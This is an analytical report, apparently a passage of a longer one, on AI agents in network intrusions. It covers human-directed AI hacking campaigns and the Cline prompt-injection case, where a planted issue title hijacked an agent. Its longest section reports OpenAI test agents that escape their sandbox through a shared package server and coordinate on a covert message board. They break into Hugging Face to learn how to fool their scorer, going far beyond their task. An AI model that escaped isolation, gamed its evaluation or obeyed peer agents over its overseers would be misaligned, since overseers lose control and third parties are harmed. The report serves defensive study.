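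AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make OpenAI's models refuse or limit help with hacking. A company's agent would usually run with these safeguards on. It might refuse to search for passwords even after a planted email had led it to export some customer records, because stealing records through a tool the agent uses every day looks much more like ordinary work than breaking into a server.

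Refusals may offer less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. KBY Technologies reports that these models trail the leading ones by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects comparable hacking ability in open models during 2027. An outsider could run such a model on their own machine and use a company's agent only as the way in. That agent's safeguards would then matter only for the requests sent through it.

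The agents in these tests also had better tools for attacking a network. Happe and Cito gave theirs full control of a machine set up for security testing. The glassware firm's support agent can't run programs, so most of the skills these experiments measure would be useless to it. It could still leave a harmful note for another agent, which these tests don't measure. A coding agent with a shell and permission to install software is much more like the test agents.

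The missing instruction matters even more for a misaligned agent, because no outsider gives it a goal that requires breaking in. The tests show what such an agent might be able to do if it treated a barrier as an obstacle to its work, but they can't show how often that would happen. It has happened at least once outside a laboratory, in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

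## Intrusions that people carried out with AI agents

Spies, criminals and security testers have used AI agents to break into real organisations. A person chose the goal in each case, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion acted without direction. The organisations' networks had real users and sometimes defenders, which most test networks lack. But the agents started outside these networks, so they had to find a way in before they could move through them.

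### Many organisations at once

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in November 2025 that attackers had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. It attributed the campaign to a well-resourced, state-sponsored Chinese group but did not name the victims, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025) puts the number of targets at more than 30. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions per attack. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work.

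Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and immediately suspended the accounts. As the model's supplier, it could interrupt the campaign without touching any victim's network. A supplier can't do this when attackers run an open-weight model on machines they control. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google suspects that a group linked to China ran such a model in cloud systems the group had broken into, where AI companies couldn't monitor it.

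A campaign that began on 31 August 2026 had far more victims. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy systems to observe attackers, found that someone had used hundreds of AI agents to attack PaperCut, print-management software used by schools and companies. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, broke into at least 440 print servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

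PaperCut had published a security notice four days earlier. Starting from an empty workspace, the attacker took just under four hours to break into the first real server. The next morning, the full campaign broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. The last break-in on GreyNoise's timeline came about 31 hours after the launch.

AI probably had less to do with those 26 seconds than it seems. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* analyses working files that the attacker left on an unprotected server. The program that attacked up to 200 targets at a time was ordinary automation. AI appears to have helped write it, sort its failures and correct its faults between runs. A person was still involved and at one point interrupted a long scan. GreyNoise's timeline also includes a request for the attacker's permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that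 the campaign is not evidence of fully autonomous attacks.

The attacker collected credentials from about 280 of the 440 servers but gained domain administrator powers at only 12 of the 395 organisations (3 per cent). The attacker did not follow up every break-in, so internal barriers did not necessarily stop the attacker at the rest. Gaining those powers took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at an American high school.

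A print server is a shared service that receives documents from machines all over an organisation. By default, PaperCut runs with the highest privileges on a Windows machine, and organisations usually connect it to Active Directory. At some victims it ran on the domain controller or under a domain administrator's account, so an attacker who compromised it had no further internal boundary to cross.

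The attacker's files also show that some barriers held, at least for a time. On 1 September, the files listed 291 failed targets. On 60 of these, the attacker could run commands on the server but could not create an administrator account. Windows denied permission on 19 of the 60, and at least 17 couldn't contact the expected domain. A boundary may have isolated those 17 from the domain's account directory, or they may never have belonged to a domain. GreyNoise also records a case in which Cloudflare's web application firewall kept the attacker out altogether.

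In another operation, an attacker who seems to have wanted money broke into an organisation's cloud systems, set up a group of agents there, and used the systems to steal thousands of credentials belonging to third parties. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the intrusion, describes it in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, and CyberInsider dates it to the second quarter of 2026. According to ITPro, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and some written instructions to plan, build and run the campaign in under six hours. That time doesn't appear to include the original break-in.

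SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the attacker supplied the instructions, but the agents handled errors and changed their internet addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's addresses. Segmenting that victim's internal network would not have protected anyone else, but limiting which outside addresses its cloud machines could contact might have. Someone who hijacks a company's coding agent could use it to attack others in the same way, and counting only the systems it can reach inside the company would miss that damage.

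### One company in under ten hours

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (September 2026) describes a ransomware case in which an attacker went much deeper into a single company's network. It reports that AI agents got through several layers of the company's defences in under ten hours. They mapped its internal services and found passwords and tokens in its code, which gave them access to the system that stored the company's secrets, including master administrative credentials. They also took keys to the company's cloud AI services.

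A human attacker set the objectives and made the important decisions, while the agents carried out the steps, shared results and adjusted their plans. The attacker got far enough to negotiate with the victim, and had the agents write an 80-page audit of the company's security weaknesses.

The store of secrets was this company's equivalent of the deployment server in the 1,000-machine example, since it held keys to many other systems.

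One barrier, branch protection, stopped the agents from planting a backdoor in the files that define the company's cloud systems. These rules govern how anyone may change the main copy of a program, and they often require a second person's approval. When they do, an agent can write a change in seconds but still has to wait for that person. Unit 42 recommends that several people review every such change.

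Paubox, relaying a report in The Register, describes a July 2026 campaign in which suspected state-linked operators used AI agents to compromise 85 user accounts and extract more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. The operation then expanded to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. The researchers who found it called it near-autonomous.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

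News emerged in October 2026 that AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for and report flaws. The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the story in detail.

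Cathedral says that within 12 hours its agents found a way in through flaws in third-party business software. The agents reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages about advanced AI models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, which held some business contact details for customers and partners and basic records of user accounts. According to Anthropic, Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with its models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also disabled the affected software until the suppliers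 confirmed a fix.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the bounty programme's rules, not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, as good research practice requires. It sees the result as a warning that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

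Cathedral and Anthropic both have something to gain from their version, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a risk everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The Salesloft thefts also showed the risk of connecting outside applications.

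The 12-hour figure also depends on when the count starts. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up. If those attempts took three days, the whole effort took 84 hours. Both accounts could be true if the 12 hours exclude the earlier attempts.

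Internal isolation may have protected the model weights, but if Cathedral kept its intrusion to the minimum, as it says, its agents may never have tried to reach them. A criminal would not have held back, though Anthropic's same-day response would have left a criminal little time too.

### Speed, number of targets and depth

The published times cover different parts of an attack:

| What the time covers | Time | What the attacker reached | Source |
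|---|---|---|---|
| Empty workspace to first victim | Just under 4 hours | One print server | GreyNoise |
| First access to domain administrator, 12 organisations | 5 to 144 minutes | Control of the Windows network | GreyNoise |
| Planning, building and running a theft campaign | Under 6 hours | Thousands of third-party credentials | ITPro |
| Intrusion into one company | Under 10 hours | Code, master credentials and cloud AI keys | Unit 42 |
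| Search for a way into Anthropic | Under 12 hours | Parts of sales, HR and IT systems | 凤凰网 |
| First phase of the July campaign | 4 days | 85 accounts and over 2,500 records | Paubox |

Unit 42 estimates that people would normally take around two weeks to do what the agents did in ten hours. That makes the agents about 34 times as fast if the two weeks are counted around the clock, or eight times as fast if they are ten eight-hour working days. The estimate is for the work of several red teams, and criminals are often quicker. In Unit 42's yearly statistics, intruders took a median of two days to steal data, and the fastest quarter took at most 72 minutes. Ten hours is therefore not unusually fast for a theft, although these agents took over far more than a thief needs. People probably did most of the work in most of the cases behind those statistics, although BusinessWorld's *AI-driven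 cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* presents the 72 minutes as the speed of AI attacks.

Even the slowest of the 12 print-server takeovers, at 144 minutes, was faster than the 3.4 hours that human intruders typically take just to make a first attempt on Active Directory. This comparison may exaggerate the difference in speed, because the 12 were the successes among 395 organisations and probably include some of the easiest networks. GreyNoise's times also seem to leave out days when the attacker left a victim alone, whereas the human figure includes any time an intruder spent asleep or busy elsewhere.

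Much of the gain in speed probably comes from shorter pauses between steps. Unit 42 stresses that the agents read the output of each step and moved straight to the next. Suppose an intrusion has 50 steps that each take five minutes to run, and a person spends 25 minutes after each one reading the results and deciding what to do. The intrusion takes 25 hours. An agent that reads and decides in one minute finishes in five hours, although no step runs faster. A barrier that only makes an intruder stop and think will therefore delay an agent much less than a person.

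AI seems to help attackers most by letting them hit more targets, though they could already hit many without it. NotPetya infected 62,000 of Maersk's machines in seven minutes without AI. But a program like NotPetya does the same thing everywhere and stops where a network differs from what its author expected. The print-server attacker kept sorting the failures by cause, changing the program and trying again. One of these corrections completed the attack on eight more servers. A person could have done this too, but probably not for hundreds of organisations in two days.

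There is less evidence that agents get deeper into a network than a skilled person would. The attacker Unit 42 described did not need a previously unknown flaw. In a report on AI and security, Sophos (2026) likewise finds that AI speeds up familiar operations, but that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack remains limited. A barrier that stops a skilled human intruder should therefore usually stop these agents too, but a company without one has less time to react.

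### Evidence that an agent did the work

Incident response firms usually have to infer from traces how much of an attack an AI carried out. Unit 42 found simultaneous calls to several AI models, notes passed between agents, and scripts that it judged to be AI-generated. During negotiations, the attacker also described the AI's role in the attack. An extortionist has reason to exaggerate that role, but the traces support at least heavy use of AI.

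Anthropic could better judge how much Claude did, because the spies used its service, but it could see less of what happened inside the victims' networks. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber traced the print-server campaign to the same attacker's server, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated investigations.

The attacker didn't fully control the print-server campaign either. They had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list. GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents deviated. Blackpoint Cyber found a later instruction to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, so the attacker may have noticed the deviation. An outsider who hijacks a company's agent may have as little control over it, and could cause more harm than they intended.

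Successful intrusions with AI agents are more likely to be reported than failed ones, as is true of human breaches. Few people would have heard of Cathedral's test if the agents had found nothing, and the days of failed attempts became known only because Anthropic mentioned them. The print-server files are unusual because they also record the attacker's failures.

These agents also all started without the valid access that a workplace agent has. Part of the ten hours in Unit 42's case went to getting in and finding credentials, so an agent that already had an account and a shell might have needed less time. As with the laboratory tests, though, the ten-hour figure is more relevant to a coding agent than to the glassware firm's support agent.

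An attacker's agents can also come to resemble a company's own during an attack. In the case Unit 42 described, the attacker used the stolen cloud keys to run AI models on the victim's account. The victim paid for the computing, and the agents' traffic could be hidden among the company's normal AI use.

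## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack either company. This is the best-documented case of misaligned agents moving through company networks, because both companies and several outside researchers published what they found.

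OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI intended the agents to have no internet access and no contact with one another. But the agents needed to install software, so their sandboxes could connect to a shared package server, which OpenAI hosted itself using a product called Artifactory.

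OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's findings, and a longer technical report gives many of the times to the minute. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI could redact the text, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the material, so some of their counts are approximate.

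### How the agents reached the internet

The trouble began in May, during tasks unrelated to hacking. In a training run on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to get online by attacking the package server, and failed, but left a file there. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board.

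The agents could do this without breaking in, because the shared credential OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write to the server. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server, which was online so that it could fetch packages.

An internal team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand their significance. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 11 June OpenAI started training a new, highly persistent model with access to the same server. This model could benefit from the messages that earlier models had left.

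On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the package server. They used it so heavily that it failed on 4 July, and the resulting investigation uncovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the routes it knew about. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

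Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair therefore lasted about a day at most, and possibly only three hours, since the earliest transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied begin at around 21:00 on 7 July. Agents also set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. Wijk and colleagues note that posting there required only the permissions needed to install packages, and that the product isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

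Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and all times are in UTC:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a spreadsheet task attacks the package server and fails |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but the run continues |
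| 4 to 6 July | The server fails, and OpenAI finds the takeover and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Agents first run code in an outside sandbox at Modal, a cloud company |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds and shares 14 Hugging Face user credentials |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain production credentials from Hugging Face |
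| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 12 July, early | Agents have high-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July, 22:59 | Agents connect the outside sandbox to Hugging Face's private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download four private code repositories |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last agent action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
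| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |

### What the agents reached

The agents attacked Hugging Face from the outside sandbox, which belonged to one of Modal's customers. Their way in was through Hugging Face's workers, the machines that process datasets uploaded by users. OpenAI lists the following as within the agents' reach by the end:

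- 41 production workers, on which they ran code
- at least one production node (a machine that hosts workers), on which they had root access, meaning full control
- a cluster, or group of machines managed as a unit, to which they had administrator-equivalent access
- four private code repositories, which they downloaded.

The agents went from running code in one worker to having administrator or host-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives the time from first foothold to root as 4 hours 53 minutes, which it attributes to Hugging Face's timeline. Counted from 16:07, that interval would end at 21:00 on 11 July, which fits OpenAI's account of the evening.

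OpenAI calls the agents' access to the cluster "administrator-equivalent" but also describes it as a read-only inventory, so by itself it let them see what the cluster contained without changing it. But the agents also started new workloads in two other connected clusters, which shows that they could change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

The agents did much less harm than their access allowed. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's finding that agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Yet the agents had collected keys to databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging platform and dozens of outside services. An outsider who had the same keys and wanted to sell data could have done far more damage.

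Hugging Face counted 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the replay page of its *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. According to the daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of these took place on 11 July, an average of about five a minute. Another 28 per cent of the total took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had obtained any credentials from Hugging Face's machines, so the total includes a good deal of preparation elsewhere.

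Wijk and colleagues count agents rather than actions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face's count of 17,613 actions averages only 25 for each of those 700, which seems implausibly few for agents that often worked for days. The true figure is probably much higher, because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered, many of them from logs on the outside sandbox.

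Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September 2026, gives further evidence of the intrusion's scale. Its investigators recovered over 80,000 pieces of attack code that agents had left in public web links. Hugging Face confirmed that the code matched its own findings and considered the pieces duplicates of code it already knew about.

### Why they attacked, and why they stopped

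Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tests, but Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the scorer to fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for clues about how to fool the scorer.

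OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, and the intrusion gained them nothing. A misaligned agent's targets are hard to predict for this reason, since a company listing what a thief would want from its network would be unlikely to list clues about another company's scorer.

The agents might have reached further if the attack had continued. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of them, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs, but don't know which one. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

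### The barriers that failed

The package server failed first, and almost all the rest of OpenAI's isolation depended on it because it could contact both the sandboxes and the internet. It had the same effect as the deployment server in the 1,000-machine example. OpenAI blocked direct connections from the sandboxes to the internet, but the agents could use a permitted connection instead.

The agents got into Hugging Face using publicly exposed credentials. The 14 user credentials were in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, and a credential for another company's service was in a public archive of leaked text. Each belonged to a legitimate user. An internal boundary can't stop someone from signing in with a valid user account and uploading a dataset, because users are allowed to do both.

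The next weakness was credentials that gave too much access. A machine that processes strangers' datasets is among the most exposed parts of a network, so it should hold as few credentials as possible. But Hugging Face's workers held production credentials, and one worker's service account could read the key to a tool that managed access to the company's clusters and listed about 54 destinations. Service accounts with fewer permissions would not have stopped the agents from running code on the first worker, but they would probably have confined them to far fewer systems. Service accounts with too many permissions were also one reason the agents advanced through OpenAI's own network, according to Willison's summary of OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

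Hugging Face also had a network boundary around its code repositories, but the agents got through it with a stolen key to the company's VPN, an encrypted network that lets approved outside machines connect as if they were inside. The agents took the key at 20:18 on 11 July, used it to connect the Modal sandbox at 22:59 on 12 July, and were downloading source code within two hours. If Hugging Face had cancelled the key during the almost 27 hours before the sandbox connected, the boundary might have protected the repositories.

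### The barriers that held

Several barriers did what their owners intended, but the agents could often get around them:

| Barrier | What it stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | A direct connection to the internet on 9 July | The agent went through the package server |
| Limits on one Hugging Face node's credential | Requests for secrets and wider cluster listings | Other agents got further with different credentials |
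| Checks on new Hugging Face accounts | Some sign-ups from OpenAI's servers, which looked like bots | Agents looked for workarounds |
| Hugging Face's process for code changes | A change reaching the production code | The proposed change closed without a merge |
| Modal's platform isolation | Spread from one customer's sandbox to Modal's own systems | Agents kept using the sandbox as a base |

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a worker and obtained the credential of the node that hosted it. The credential let the agent read information about that node and its workload, but Hugging Face's systems denied its other requests, a good example of least privilege. If every credential on the workers had been as limited, the agents would have needed another flaw to get much further.

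It is less clear that the process for code changes stopped anything. On 13 July, agents altered a private repository, proposed the change as a draft and triggered an automatic build that contacted an outside address. OpenAI reports that the proposal was closed and the branch disappeared, but doesn't say who closed it. If an agent closed it to clean up, the incident doesn't show that a reviewer would have caught the change. Even if a reviewer closed it, the build had already run the agents' code.

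Modal states that the agents did not compromise its platform or isolation. In a statement relayed by Willison, it adds that a customer had published an entry point with no sign-in check, so anyone on the internet could use that customer's sandboxes. Modal's account is the best evidence from the incident that isolation can confine agents with full control of a container. But the agents were using the sandbox as a base for attacking somebody else and may never have tried hard to get out of it. At OpenAI, where agents were trying to get out, two separately took over the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox.

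### How long the two companies took to notice

OpenAI has several possible detection times because its agents compromised more than one system:

| Company | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents take over the package server, 26 June | Outage investigation, 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI | Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| OpenAI | Agents obtain Hugging Face's credentials, 11 July | OpenAI makes the connection, 20 July | About 9 days |
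| Hugging Face | Agents obtain its credentials, 11 July | Detection, probably 13 July | About 2 days |

Hugging Face did not publish the exact time of detection, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places it "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July at the earliest. If staff noticed the intrusion on that Monday, between midnight and the last recorded action in the afternoon, detection took between 43 and 58 hours. That is shorter than the median dwell time for human intrusions, which is three days in Sophos' cases and 14 days in Mandiant's.

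Hugging Face still responded too slowly to stop the agents, which did most of their work over the weekend and had copied the four repositories by early Monday. If it had reacted within 12 hours of the first leak, it would have caught them about half an hour after they ran their first command. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

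Hugging Face detected the attack with the help of AI tools that sort through security alerts. When it tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A company that plans to use AI to investigate agents should therefore check beforehand that its model will analyse attack logs.

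OpenAI's main failure was in its response. On 27 June, at most 28 hours after agents took over the package server, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the research network. Responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents entered Hugging Face two weeks later.

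OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, though it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for not reflecting enough on the company's decisions and safety culture. The criticism seems fair, since a company that wants to copy OpenAI's new monitoring needs to know why people disregarded the old monitoring.

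Much of the damage inside OpenAI's network on 19 July came after its monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. Staff did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained root access to a machine in the research cluster.

The two companies found out almost by accident that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about credentials it had found in its investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

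OpenAI says its current monitoring, which uses AI to read the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the claim is weaker evidence than a successful test on a new case. If the page had come exactly one day before the first leak, the agents would already have spent two days on the internet and taken over the Modal customer's sandbox.

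The June alert shows that a page only helps if someone acts on it, so OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may be the more important change. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers.

### Was this just poor isolation?

Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was an operational security failure more than a sign of new AI capability. OpenAI took a model that was good at finding flaws, told it to persist, and put it in an environment where one shared component connected everything. Security engineers have known for decades that a sandbox may fail and that other barriers must then limit the damage. Elastic, which sells security software, also finds the route through Hugging Face familiar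 and says its existing detection rules cover such behaviour.

OpenAI says that basic defences still matter but that the threat has changed. It calls the intrusion the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Agents in such a collective can try many routes at once, share what they find and continue where others stopped, so companies can no longer assume that attackers have a human team's limits on attention and coordination.

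Horatau is right about the first boundary. The message board required no break-in, and the agents' main way out was a server that OpenAI had connected to the internet on purpose. A separate package server for each agent, filled in advance and cut off from the internet, would have closed both routes. But he seems to be wrong that the clean-up after the first compromise left behind the key material that agents used on 19 July. OpenAI dates the theft of the server's signing key to 13 July, a week after that clean-up.

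Poor isolation only partly explains the intrusion. The agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in the package server between 26 June and 13 July. At Hugging Face, they used another unknown flaw to obtain production credentials 19 hours after finding the user credentials. A company can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, so as agents find such flaws faster, its security depends more on the defenses an attacker meets after exploiting one.

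Sharing discoveries makes this worse. Suppose each of 700 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way through a barrier. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 50 per cent. On average, fewer than one gets through if the agents can't communicate, but if they share a message board, one success can let all 700 through. Isolating agents from one another is therefore useful even when it doesn't make any single agent less capable.

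The real agents shared discoveries in this way. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90 per cent took part in the attack, most of them joining after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. Still, a few agents made the decisive discoveries, and the same agent found both the user credentials and the first flaw at Hugging Face. The group also wasted effort on conflicts and duplicated work.

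Horatau and OpenAI recommend much the same defences, but there is still disagreement about whether these will be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The intrusion doesn't show whether the defences would be enough, because neither OpenAI's research network nor Hugging Face's clusters had the layered isolation that Horatau recommends.

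OpenAI may look more responsible if the intrusion was an ordinary failure. Schneier asks why the company isn't facing charges under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the internet in 1988.

### OpenAI's new network design

OpenAI first removed the package server from this research environment and cut off all outbound connections from its sandboxes. In its longer-term design, OpenAI assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox, a supporting service or a whole cluster, and tries to leave the agent few ways out.

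High-risk agents are no longer allowed to reach the internet, either directly or through another system. When a task needs web content, they can use only a service that holds stored copies. Other research workloads may be allowed, case by case, to fetch live pages through this service. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, and separate network rules at the sandbox and the cluster restrict it.

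The second set adds little if a single stolen administrator key can switch off both sets. OpenAI addresses this by preventing sandboxes and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. That restriction would have mattered on 19 July, when agents used stolen credentials to create new connections between the research network and the internet.

The store of web copies is a shared service, so the design still includes the kind of component that failed. The risk depends largely on whether one agent can write something there that another can read. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can contact, and it plans to use its own models to keep testing whether the boundaries hold.

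### How far the incident applies to other companies

The conditions at OpenAI made an attack unusually likely. As in the UK institute's tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and their tasks required skills that an intruder needs.

Impossible tasks were another major cause. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join the board. Agents have less reason to look for a way around a barrier if they can report failure and stop.

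About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and never intended to release. But the remaining 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models' tendency to attack outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. This suggests that an ordinary company faces a much lower risk per agent, although the experiments used the same hacking tests and the results may not apply to office work.

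The events of May suggest that the incident was not just a product of hacking tests. The first agent to attack the package server was trying to fill in a spreadsheet, and the first to leave a note was looking for a missing scientific file. Another agent in training had to post on a simulated social media site with a particular timestamp, found no setting for it, and took full control of the machine to change the time. Companies give agents tasks with missing files and broken tools every day. Most of those agents will presumably report the problem, but OpenAI's figures don't show how many would do something else.

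The agents also took on goals from one another's messages. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have treated such messages as instructions, and that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in some settings. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify.

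## Agents redirected by injected text

Confirmed attacks in which planted text redirected a workplace agent are still rare. Most public cases are flaws that researchers found, demonstrated and reported to the vendor. A demonstration can prove that an agent could have reached certain data, but researchers normally stop there, so it is weak evidence of how much further an attacker would have gone.

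### The attack on Cline

The best-documented real attack began with the title of a bug report. Cline is an AI coding assistant whose makers have announced five million installs. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort the reports (called issues) that anyone with an account could file on Cline's GitHub page. The agent could run shell commands. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who discovered the flaw, reports in *Clinejection* (2026) that an instruction planted in an issue's title could make the agent run an outsider's commands.

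The agent had little direct access to anything valuable. Its GitHub token had restricted permissions, and the only secret it could directly access was the key to its own AI model. The keys for publishing Cline's software belonged to a separate automated job, which released a test version every night. But the agent and the nightly job used the same build cache, a store of ready-made components, and the nightly job ran whatever it found there. An outsider who controlled the agent could therefore take over the nightly job through the cache and steal its keys, which could also be used to publish the version that ordinary users install.

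Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January, tried several more times to get an answer, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent the same day and replaced its keys, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry from which developers install software packages. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working Cline keys. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

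At 3.26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It remained available for about eight hours, until Cline released a clean version, withdrew the bad one and revoked the right token. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

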